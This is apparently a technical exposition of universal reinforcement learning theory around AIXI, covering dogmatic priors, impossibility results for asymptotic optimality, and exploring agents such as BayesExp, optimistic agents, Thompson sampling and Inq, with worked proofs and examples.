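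Treating all names equally would be undesirable for an agent. The indifference prior does this for actions by giving the same weight to every way of relabelling the two buttons at every step, which leaves the agent no reason to prefer any action. A useful prior must favour some labellings over others, such as those that stay the same from one step to the next.

Averaging over machines with freely chosen weights does not rule out dogmatic priors either. Young puts a prior over all universal machines, averages their individual priors, and proves that the resulting mixtures are exactly the original universal mixtures. Every dogmatic prior is therefore such an average for some choice of weights. Young regards this as a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines. If some machines are better suited to induction than others, arbitrary weights over all universal machines will not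 single them out.

Another candidate is a symmetric prior. Leike and Hutter note that it seems natural to choose a prior under which an agent that acts at random has an intelligence of 1/2. One way to get this is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. At the start this cancels the threat of hell, because an environment that punishes a deviation with hell has a mirror image that rewards it with heaven. But if the dogmatic environment first gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, its mirror image first gives a reward of 0. An agent that receives 1 can then rule out the mirror image, and it faces the same threat as before.

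The best evidence for natural machines comes from a practical test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the intelligence measure into a test by sampling random programs from a very simple universal machine called BF. They accepted that problematic machines exist but expected a simple and natural one to give sensible results, and it did. BF was the first and only machine they tried, and several small changes to it made no qualitative difference. They acknowledge that this is a single data point. The test also only ranks existing agents on sampled programs, so it does not show that AIXI would explore enough with BF as its universal computer. However, Leike and Hutter prove only that bad universal machines exist, not that an ordinary programming language is one of them.

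### Training the agent first

Another reply is to accept an imperfect prior and correct it with experience. An operator could override the agent's actions during a learning phase, so that it sees what happens when it deviates. This works immediately against the dogmatic prior described above. After one forced deviation, $\nu$ predicts reward 0 forever, so the first positive reward refutes it, and the agent then plans with the ordinary mixture $\xi$.

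However, the training fails with a slightly different prior. Suppose that the learning phase lasts $n$ steps, and let $\nu$ allow every action until step $n$ and send the agent to hell for its first deviation after that. The learning phase gives no evidence against $\nu$, so the argument with odds of 100 to 1 still applies afterwards. Describing the new environment takes only about $K(n)$ more bits, which is very few if $n$ is a round number. So for every learning phase of fixed length, there is a universal prior with which it fails. With a given prior, a long enough phase may succeed, but the operator would have to know the prior well to work out how long it must be.

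A bad prior can also make an agent too bold. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to an environment that is just like the real one except that some destructive act brings reward 1 forever. The agent will then commit the act as soon as it can, and no safe training could have tested whether the reward is real. A learning phase thus helps with errors that the agent can discover early and without much harm, but the prior still has to be reasonable about everything else.

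Existing data could take the place of some of this training. Young's average over machines can learn from a collection of sequences, because each sequence shifts weight towards the machines that predicted it well. If the true source of the data has a weight of $2^{-20}$, the mixture's total excess loss is at most 20 bits, or an average of at most 0.02 bits per sequence over 1,000 sequences. *From AGI to ASI* similarly suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Both ideas would probably produce a more sensible prior than an arbitrary machine does. But Young's bound is about prediction, and recorded data cannot rule out a threat that concerns only what this agent does later.

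### Probability that the prior leaves out

Even fixing the machine and the weights does not completely determine a policy's value. Some programs in AIXI's mixture produce percepts for a while and then run forever without producing any more. No algorithm can identify all these programs, so the mixture has to include them. As a result, the probabilities the mixture assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1.

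The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, after which it gets no more reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument for this and proposes that the missing probability may instead express total ignorance about what happens next. The mixture then stands for a family of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. The paper values a policy by its worst case over this family, using a generalised average called the Choquet integral.

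The paper's example is a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives reward 1. Action 2 gives reward 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 brings its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so under the death interpretation it is worth

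$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac23,$$

and action 1 is better. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent assumes the worst possible rewards after the percepts stop. Only rewards of 1 and 2 exist here, so the worst case is 1 per step. Action 2 is then worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\big(2\cdot 2^{-t} + 1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\big) = \tfrac43,$$

and is better than action 1.

Under the death interpretation, subtracting 1 from every reward also changes the agent's preference, though such a shift would normally be harmless. Action 1 is then worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3, so even an agent that interprets silence as death now prefers action 2. Death still has a value of 0, which was below every reward before the shift but equals the lowest reward after it.

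The two interpretations agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, as in most of the theory. Missing probability then has the same effect on value as probability of hell. A program that copies $\xi$ and falls silent at the first deviation from $\pi$ would therefore make AIXI just as dogmatic as one that gives reward 0 from then on. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore the programs that have fallen silent and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This would remove the threat of silence but not of hell. The paper does not settle which interpretation is correct and acknowledges that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

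### Optimality relative to a prior

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. At the time, they considered every remaining optimality result for AIXI either trivial or subjective.

*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-authored, still calls AIXI the theoretical upper bound of intelligence. It describes the universal prior as motivated from first principles and not arbitrary, but later says that the choice of universal Turing machine, though often considered irrelevant, may matter in practice. For an agent, this understates the problem. First principles may support giving more weight to simpler environments, but the dogmatic prior also gives more weight to environments that are simple by its own machine's measure.

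Optimality relative to a prior still means something. Someone with good reason to put the odds of hell at 100 to 1 would be right to conform, so the dogmatic agent's mistake is in its prior, not its planning. If we can defend a particular prior as a fair summary of what is known before the agent acts, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior is the best choice by that standard, and balanced Pareto optimality specifies exactly how much worse any alternative would be. But a prior's being universal is not enough to defend it in this way. Over a finite lifetime, every policy is the only Bayes-optimal one for some universal prior, so if we know only that an agent is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, we know nothing about what it will do.

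Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies almost entirely on its prior. The prior's biases then persist because the agent never tests them. An agent that explores more than its prior recommends can overcome these biases, whichever machine defines the prior, but it is then no longer Bayes-optimal.

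## Why can no deterministic agent be sure of acting optimally in the end?

To judge whether such extra exploration is worthwhile, we need a standard other than Bayes-optimality. The usual one is asymptotic optimality, which is defined without a prior. Leike considers it the only objective notion of optimality for general reinforcement learning that is neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes asymptotic optimality as a retreat from bounding lost reward to requiring only that the agent make the best of its situation. Hutter's two early counterexamples don't rule out this weaker standard, because an agent's actions no longer matter once it is in hell, and the search in OnlyOne eventually ends. However, no deterministic agent can meet the strong version of the standard in every computable environment.

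### Two environments that look the same

Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no deterministic agent can be sure of acting optimally in the end. They take any deterministic policy $\pi$ that succeeds in one simple environment and construct a second environment where it fails.

In the first environment, $\mu$, the agent has two actions. "Up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. The best policy is to play up forever, which has a value of 1/2.

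Let $n_t$ be the smallest number of steps, counting from step $t$, that carry more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, $n_t$ is 29 for every $t$. A run of downs is "long" if it starts at some step $t$ and lasts for $n_t$ steps.

1. *The policy must stop making long runs in $\mu$.* At the start of a long run, the agent is about to get nothing for more than a quarter of the remaining weight and at most 1/2 for the rest. Its value is therefore below $\frac12 \cdot \frac34 = \frac38$, which is more than 1/8 short of the optimum. If $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal, this can happen only finitely often, so there is a step $T$ after which $\pi$ never starts another long run.
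2. *The second environment hides a prize.* Let $\nu$ be the same as $\mu$ before step $T$. From step $T$ on, up still gives 1/2 and down still gives 0, but if the agent makes a long run of downs, the last down of that run gives 1, and so does every later down.
3. *The policy never finds the prize.* As long as $\pi$ makes no long run, $\nu$ gives exactly the same rewards as $\mu$. The policy is deterministic, so it also takes the same actions as in $\mu$, and these include no long run after $T$. It never gets more than 1/2 on any step.
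4. *The best policy does much better.* An agent that plays only down from step $t \ge T$ gets 0 for the first $n_t - 1$ steps. These carry at most a quarter of the weight, because $n_t$ is the smallest number that carries more. After that it gets 1 forever, so its value is at least 3/4.

Hence

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \tfrac34 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac14 \qquad \text{for every } t \ge T.$$

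The gap between the value of $\pi$ and the optimal value does not shrink to zero, so $\pi$ is not asymptotically optimal in $\nu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would have to give up a reward of 1/2 on each of 28 steps to get 1 on every later step, and it never does.

Every deterministic policy therefore fails in one of two ways. If it keeps making long runs, it keeps making mistakes that lose reward in $\mu$. If it stops, there is some $\nu$ in which it misses the prize forever. Lattimore and Hutter explain that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, and the environment can then change without the agent noticing.

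Neither $\mu$ nor $\nu$ contains a trap, so this failure has a different cause from the one in Heaven and Hell. The agent can start a long run at any time, and no earlier mistake prevents it from reaching the prize.

The strong standard is in one respect harder to meet than sublinear regret. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent starts a run of 29 downs at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, and otherwise plays up unless it finds the prize. In $\mu$ it makes 15 runs in the first million steps and loses about 218 of 500,000 units of reward. In $\nu$ it finds the prize on its first run after $T$, whatever $T$ is. Its average loss per step goes to zero in all these environments, but it fails the strong standard in $\mu$ because its value falls more than 1/8 below the optimal value with every run.

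### What the theorem covers

The theorem holds for the class of all deterministic computable environments and for every larger class, since a policy that fails in one environment fails in any class containing that environment. The proof uses only $\mu$ and one version of $\nu$ for each possible $T$. If there were finitely many versions, the agent could wait until the last possible $T$, make one long run, and then settle on the better action for good. This strategy fails here because $T$ can be arbitrarily large.

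The policy $\pi$ need not be computable. A program for $\nu$ only has to contain the number $T$ and a way to calculate $n_t$, so $\nu$ is computable even if $\pi$ isn't and nobody can work out $T$. Unlimited computing power therefore doesn't help the agent.

The discount function must be computable, because otherwise $\nu$ might not be. It must also give the future some weight at every step, since an agent with a finite lifetime has no behaviour in the limit. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly asymptotically optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but they expect these functions to be pathological. All the well-known discount functions are computable.

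Leike emphasises that the theorem holds only for deterministic policies. The proof needs a fixed last long run of exploration, and a stochastic policy may have none, because it can explore forever with a probability that shrinks towards zero. For a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment, the gap at each step is not random, so it equals its expected value. The theorem therefore also rules out asymptotic optimality in mean for these policies.

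### How foresight makes exploration expensive

Weak asymptotic optimality allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its life they take up shrinks to zero, so it seems to solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter considered this the weakest standard of its kind that still makes sense, and believed that an agent needs at least this much freedom to learn the true environment. The agent that makes runs of 29 downs at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on meets this standard in $\mu$ and in every version of $\nu$.

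Whether a deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal depends on the discount function. If $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the weight remaining at step $t$ is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, and half of it falls on the next $t$ steps. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with this discount function, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments.

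This proof also has two environments. In the first, up gives 1/2 and down gives 1/4. Suppose the agent plays down from step $s$ to step $2s-1$, which doubles its age. At a step $t$ during this run, the fraction of the remaining weight that falls before step $2s$ is $1 - t/(2s)$, so the gap is

$$\tfrac14\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2s}\Big).$$

During the first half of the run, the gap is at least 1/16. That half makes up a quarter of all the steps the agent has taken by the end of the run, so the average gap up to that point is at least 1/64. If the agent makes infinitely many such runs, the average keeps returning to at least 1/64 and cannot converge to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore make no such runs after some step $T$.

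In the second environment, if the agent makes a run of down after $T$ that doubles its age, the reward for down rises to 1 from then on. The policy never makes such a run, so it never gets more than 1/2. An agent that plays only down from step $t$ gets 1/4 for the next $t$ steps, which carry half the weight, and 1 after that, so its value is $\frac18 + \frac12 = \frac58$. The policy's value is therefore at least 1/8 below optimal at every step from $T$ on, and the average gap does not go to zero either.

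An agent loses so much reward to exploration here because each attempt must last so long. An agent that values rewards a thousand steps ahead can miss a large reward that takes a thousand steps to reach, and shorter attempts do not reveal it. Leike concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. He illustrates this with a path about one horizon long that leads to a large reward but opens only at some unknown step $k$. A failed attempt shows only that the path has not opened yet, so the agent has to walk the whole path again later. If the horizon stays at 459 steps, each attempt becomes a negligible part of the agent's life as it ages, but if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each attempt takes up a fixed fraction of its life.

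According to Leike, Lattimore generalised the result in 2013 to all discount functions whose effective horizon does not grow more slowly than time. This includes all power discounting, $\gamma_k = k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. Steeper discounting shortens the horizon but doesn't stop it from growing with the agent's age. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is about nine times the agent's age for $\beta = 3$ and about 0.6 times its age for $\beta = 11$.

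The table gives the effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ under three discount functions. No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any of them.

| Discount weights | Horizon at age 10,000 | Horizon at age 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic policy be weakly asymptotically optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99^k$ | 459 | 459 | Yes |
| $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | About 940 | About 9,200 | Yes |
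| $1/(k(k+1))$ | 990,000 | 99,000,000 | No |

Foresight helps an agent in finite MDPs, because the exploration that Hutter's self-optimising theorem relies on takes up a smaller share of the horizon as the horizon grows. In the class of all computable environments, however, the path to a prize can be as long as the horizon, so a more patient agent has longer paths to check.

The discount function matters a great deal, which is awkward because it is supposed to describe the agent's preferences, not its ability to learn. Lattimore and Hutter call the choice of discount function a major philosophical challenge. They wanted to allow growing horizons partly because people generally become less short-sighted as they age. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by replacing discounting with a restriction to environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative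 results still hold in that setting, while their positive result for geometric discounting is lost.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Under geometric discounting, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists, but AIXI is not one. Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture about AIXI in 2010, and his result applies to every Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is fixed in advance and whose model class contains all computable environments. He returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

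Leike gives a version of the proof with two actions. In the environment $\mu$, "exploit" gives reward 1/2. "Explore" starts a stretch of steps with reward 0, whatever the agent does, and then returns the agent to where it began. If the agent starts exploring at step $t$, the stretch is long enough to use up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that takes 688 steps at $t = 1{,}000$ and 1,375 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. An agent that explores therefore loses nearly all its value, and the loss increases with $t$.

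Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Each time it started exploring, at some step $t$, its true value would be at most $1/t$. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of that value would approach the true value, and so would also go to zero. But nothing the agent sees contradicts $\mu$, so the weight of $\mu$ never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. An agent that always exploits gets 1/2 in $\mu$, so the Bayes-optimal agent's highest estimated value is always at least $w(\mu)/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent stops exploring at some step $t_0$.

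Now take an environment that is the same as $\mu$ until $t_0$, but in which exploring after that gives reward 1 forever. The agent sees the same things it saw in $\mu$, so it keeps exploiting. Its value is 1/2 and the optimal value is 1, so the gap is 1/2 at every step from $t_0$ on. The agent therefore fails the strong, mean and weak versions of asymptotic optimality. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and further exploration is not worthwhile.

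A small example shows why the agent stops for good instead of trying again after a long wait. Suppose the prior gives weight 0.1 to $\mu$, where exploring never pays, and weight $0.9 \cdot 2^{-k}$ to an environment where it starts to pay at step $k$. An agent that has explored at step 4 without success can rule out every $k$ up to 4. All the later values of $k$ together have a weight of only 0.056, against 0.1 for $\mu$. The probability that exploring pays is then at most 0.36, however long the agent waits, because exploiting gives no evidence either way. If exploring doesn't pay, the agent's value is at most 1/5, since its age is at least 5. Exploring is therefore worth at most

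$$0.36 \cdot 1 + 0.64 \cdot \tfrac15 \approx 0.49,$$

while exploiting is worth at least 0.5. The weights of infinitely many environments have a finite sum, so the weight left for late changes must eventually become too small to justify another test.

Greater patience helped with the two buttons because a test took only one press. In Orseau's kind of environment, a longer horizon means a longer stretch without reward, so greater patience doesn't help, because the reward lost by testing grows along with the possible gain.

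A natural universal machine would not help either, even if it ruled out dogmatic priors, because Orseau's argument works for every prior. A better prior may make the agent explore more, but the agent will still stop exploring in $\mu$ at some point, and there will be a computable environment that changes after that point.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* draws a further conclusion from the version of Hutter's self-optimising theorem for gaps averaged over time. If a policy's average gap went to zero in every environment and on every history, including histories produced by other agents, then AIXI's would too. AIXI's does not, so no such policy exists for the class of all computable environments. A policy can become optimal in that class only by collecting the evidence itself.

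### Is it a mistake to stop?

Lattimore and Hutter found Orseau's result somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against exploitation in a principled way. Leike and Hutter reply in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the balance is principled in the sense of being Bayes-optimal, but that the amount of exploration it produces varies enormously with the prior.

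Orseau defends AIXI similarly in his 2013 abstract, acknowledging that it can be suboptimal "in a certain sense" but calling its behaviour "still the most rational one". This is correct by the agent's own beliefs, because AIXI maximises expected reward in its mixture and would explore further if it expected to gain from doing so. In the same way, someone who has had several bad meals at a restaurant may reasonably stop going there, and will then never find out that the cook has changed.

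*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also defends AIXI, because endless exploration is dangerous. According to the paper, AIXI may reasonably decide that more exploration "is not worth the risk". Dai quotes this remark in an online comment on the paper and asks why the conclusion is then not simply to use Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality.

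Orseau's proof shows that a bad environment exists for every Bayes-optimal agent, but not that this environment is likely. With a sensible prior, it may be a strange world in which exploring fails for a very long time and would yield reward only after the agent has stopped exploring. Failure there is weak evidence that AIXI would do badly in ordinary environments. But a dogmatic agent is also rational by its own beliefs, so unless we have an independent reason to trust the prior, the low probability it gives the bad environment is little evidence of how much reward the agent will actually get.

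The two standards conflict less at the start of the agent's life than this suggests. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight. An agent could act exactly like AIXI for those steps and then switch to a weakly asymptotically optimal policy, and its initial value in AIXI's mixture would be within 0.01 of the maximum. The standards conflict at the switch, because the next 459 steps then carry 99% of the remaining weight, and a Bayes-optimal agent would prefer to put off the extra exploration again.

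## Which agents do become optimal in the end, and how?

To become optimal in every computable environment, an agent has to keep exploring forever, often for a whole effective horizon at a time, and still use almost all its steps to collect reward. Several known agents do this. They differ in what makes them explore and in whether they must finish an exploration once they start it.

### Random bursts

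Lattimore and Hutter's agent in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* doesn't need a prior. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments, in any order, and follows two rules.

1. It acts optimally for the first environment in the list that agrees with its whole history.
2. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts $\log t$ steps. During a burst it picks every action at random.

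In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts of exploration, which take about 100 steps in total. Under geometric discounting, this policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment.

The agent drops a model only when the history contradicts it, so it moves forward through its list of models and never passes the true environment $\mu$. From some step on, it therefore keeps a single model $\nu$. Suppose the best policy for $\nu$ did clearly worse in $\mu$ than the best policy for $\mu$ on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. At those steps, $\nu$ would have to be wrong about what one of the two policies leads to within the next effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and two actions, a random burst matches a given policy for the whole horizon of seven steps with probability 1/128. Infinitely many bursts would start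 at such steps, so one would eventually follow the policy that $\nu$ is wrong about and expose the error, and the agent would drop $\nu$. The share of steps on which the best policy for $\nu$ does clearly worse must therefore shrink to zero, and the agent follows this policy on all but a vanishing share of steps.

The bursts have to last longer than the horizon. Under geometric discounting the horizon is fixed, so bursts of length $\log t$ eventually exceed it. Lattimore and Hutter expected the proof to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than $\log t$.

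The bursts reach a length of seven steps around step 1,100. If only one sequence of seven actions reveals the error, the agent needs 128 further bursts on average, and the last comes around step $10^{58}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bursts don't reach the horizon of 459 steps until around step $10^{199}$.

### Exploring to gain information

Lattimore and Hutter believed that a similar exploration rule would also make AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal. BayesExp, which Lattimore described in a 2013 doctoral thesis, adds exploration to AIXI but chooses its exploratory actions based on what it expects to learn from them.

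The measure of learning is information gain, the distance between the agent's weights before and after new percepts:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid \text{new history}) \log \frac{w(\nu \mid \text{new history})}{w(\nu \mid \text{old history})}.$$

In the earlier example with two buttons and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, pressing B once has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits. Pressing A, which AIXI does forever when $\gamma = 0.3$, gives no information.

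BayesExp acts like AIXI while the most informative policy for the next effective horizon has an expected information gain below a threshold. When the gain exceeds the threshold, BayesExp follows that policy for the whole horizon. The threshold slowly falls to zero, and once it is low enough, the agent tests B.

Exploration takes up a vanishing share of time because the amount to learn is limited. Suppose the prior has an entropy of 20 bits, which is the most information the agent can expect to gain in its whole life. If the agent explores only when it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits, it starts at most 200 exploration phases on average over its prior. Each phase lasts one horizon, so with a horizon of 459 steps, exploration takes up at most 91,800 steps on average.

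Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in countable classes of stochastic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. It explores so thoroughly that it learns to predict the results of actions it no longer takes.

This thoroughness can be wasteful. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) consider a choice between one option with a return between 0 and 0.3 and another with a return between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores to reduce uncertainty picks the first option, which Sunehag and Hutter call irrational because even the best return from that option is lower than the worst return from the other.

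### Optimism

Their alternative is an agent that investigates only whether its environment is as good as it might be. In the simplest form, the agent has a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments.

1. Among the environments that agree with the history, it picks the one with the highest optimal value from the present step on.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment until a percept contradicts it.
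3. It discards every environment that the history has contradicted and starts again.

From some step on, this agent acts exactly optimally. The class is finite, so the contradictions eventually stop. After the last one, the agent receives the reward that its chosen environment predicts. This is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true environment, because the true environment was among the candidates and the agent chose the one with the highest value. The agent may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, but such errors no longer reduce its reward. The impossibility theorem for deterministic agents doesn't apply because it requires an infinite class.

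Sunehag and Hutter also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal is at most

$$(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

A false environment predicts the coming rewards correctly until one effective horizon before observations contradict it, so it can cause bad steps only within that horizon. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is about 460 steps, so a class of 1,000 environments allows at most about 460,000 bad steps.

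In general, no agent can avoid this linear growth with the number of environments, and OnlyOne, with its million possible actions, shows why. But many classes have more structure. Sunehag and Hutter describe environments as sets of laws, each of which predicts some features of the next observation. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent discards every environment that contains that law. For example, if the observation is an unknown constant string of 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 environments but only 40 laws, two for each bit. Only 20 of the laws are false, so the bound falls from about 480 million bad steps to about 9,200.

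Optimism is not rational in the usual Bayesian sense. Suppose a third option returns between 0.2 and 0.85. An agent that considers all returns in each option's range equally likely expects 0.525 from it and 0.75 from the option between 0.7 and 0.8. The optimist still tries the third option because it might return 0.85. Sunehag and Hutter defend this for an agent that will face many such choices but cannot plan its whole life in advance. They argue that what the agent learns may be useful beyond its planning horizon.

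Optimism can also partly remedy bad priors. An agent can keep several universal mixtures, each from a different universal machine that someone considers natural, and plan with the one that gives the highest value. Suppose one mixture comes from a dogmatic prior containing a threat of hell, and another is the ordinary mixture from which that prior was built. The threat then has no effect, because the ordinary mixture never gives a lower optimal value. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, such an agent's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, provided that from some step on at least one mixture always gives an optimal value no lower than the true one. Orseau's environments show that this condition can fail, because a mixture may give too little weight to a prize that appears late.

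For a countable class, the agent can start with a few environments and keep adding more. The error bound then depends on how fast it adds them.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is named after William Thompson, who proposed it for bandits in 1933. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments. The agent repeats two steps.

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, with the current posterior weights as probabilities.
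2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fixed sequence that decreases to zero.

This agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. The theorem holds however fast the horizon grows, so it covers the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, under which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments.

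The proof has to get from on-policy convergence, which concerns only what the agent does, to a statement about the best policy.

With probability 1, each environment's posterior weight converges, and the weight of the true environment $\mu$ does not go to zero. From some step on, a finite set of environments has almost all the weight, and their weights hardly change.

By on-policy convergence, the environments that still hold most of the weight assign nearly the same probabilities to what happens when the agent follows its own policy.

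*The environments' predictions also agree under each other's optimal policies.* Because the agent samples environments by weight, it draws any environment that keeps a weight of at least $w_{\min}$ twice in a row with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. It then follows that environment's optimal policy for a full horizon. If $w_{\min} = 0.1$ and two environments' predictions differ by at most 0.0001 under the agent's overall behaviour, they differ by at most $0.0001 / w_{\min}^2 = 0.01$ under this policy.

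*The drawn policy is nearly optimal.* Let $\rho$ be the environment that the agent has drawn, and let $\beta$ be a small error that shrinks over time. Then

$$V_\mu^* = V_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu} \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi^*_\mu} + 3\beta \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi^*_\rho} + 3\beta \;\le\; V_\mu^{\pi^*_\rho} + 6\beta.$$

The outer inequalities hold because each of the two policies has nearly the same value under $\mu$ as under $\rho$, and the middle one holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy for $\rho$. The agent's value is therefore within $6\beta$ of the optimum with probability approaching 1. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the expected gap also goes to zero.

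AIXI lacks the third step. It may give a promising environment a weight of 0.1 forever and never try that environment's optimal policy, whereas Thompson sampling tries it about one time in ten.

The same commitment to a drawn environment prevents strong optimality. Leike and colleagues give an example with two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the environment $\nu_\infty$, taking $\beta$ always gives reward 1/2, while taking $\alpha$ moves the agent to a side state with no reward. From there, $\beta$ leads straight back, and a second $\alpha$ wastes one more step. The environment $\nu_k$ is the same until step $k$, after which taking $\alpha$ twice in a row leads to a prize.

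Suppose the true environment is $\nu_\infty$. No finite history rules out all the $\nu_k$, so the agent keeps sampling them, and with probability 1 it takes two $\alpha$s in a row infinitely often. After the first $\alpha$, the optimal action is to turn back, which has value $\gamma/2$. But the agent is following the policy for $\nu_k$, which takes the second $\alpha$, so its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is therefore at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$, or 1/8 at $\gamma = 0.5$, and it recurs infinitely often. The expected gap still goes to zero because these attempts become rarer.

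Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* later describes it as weakly optimal and cites their paper, but their paper proves only optimality in mean, which doesn't imply weak optimality.

Thompson sampling explores more selectively than BayesExp, since it tries only policies that are optimal in some environment it still considers possible. It can still explore far more than a Bayes-optimal agent. For example, an agent might face 1,001 levers, where the first always gives 0.995, an unknown one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal weights on the possible environments, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever. A Thompson agent that draws a new environment after every pull tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one. After 1,000 steps,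 it has lost about 500 units of reward and the Bayes-optimal agent has lost 5. But the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.005 per step, so the Thompson agent is ahead after about 100,000 steps.

### How random choices make strong optimality possible

Until 2019, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. No deterministic policy can be, and the proof of this suggests how a stochastic one might succeed. In that proof, taking the action "down" 29 times in a row unlocks a prize only after some unknown step $T$, and a deterministic agent may make its last such run before then.

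Suppose instead that the agent plays down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/29}$, choosing independently at each step, until it finds the prize. The probability that it starts a run of 29 downs at step $t$ is about $1/t$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many runs, and the agent finds the prize whatever $T$ is. The probability of playing down at any single step still goes to zero, so where there is no prize, the expected loss over the coming horizon also goes to zero on every history. This policy is strongly optimal in all the environments that defeat deterministic agents.

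The agent has to choose afresh at each step. If it instead decided with probability $1/t$ to play down 29 times in a row, it would explore about as often, but its value at the start of each run would be more than 1/8 below the optimum. Like Thompson sampling, it would be optimal in mean but not strongly optimal. The disadvantage of choosing afresh is that the probability of playing down falls extremely slowly, reaching one in ten only at step $10^{29}$.

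Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, extends this idea to all computable environments. It explores by "expeditions". An $m$-step expedition is a plan for the next $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, both new ones and those that would have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. For each one, it takes the next action of that expedition with probability

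$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \cdot \text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it takes AIXI's action. There are at most $m$ expeditions of length $m$ to consider, so these probabilities add up to at most

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{m}{m^2(m+1)} = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{m(m+1)} = 1.$$

Inq never commits to a whole expedition, so to complete a ten-step expedition it must choose the expedition's next action ten times in a row. Each of these choices has probability at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing the expedition is below one in $10^{30}$.

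*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments if its horizon is bounded, as under geometric discounting. The prior must also have finite entropy, so Inq's prior weights fall slightly faster with complexity than AIXI's.

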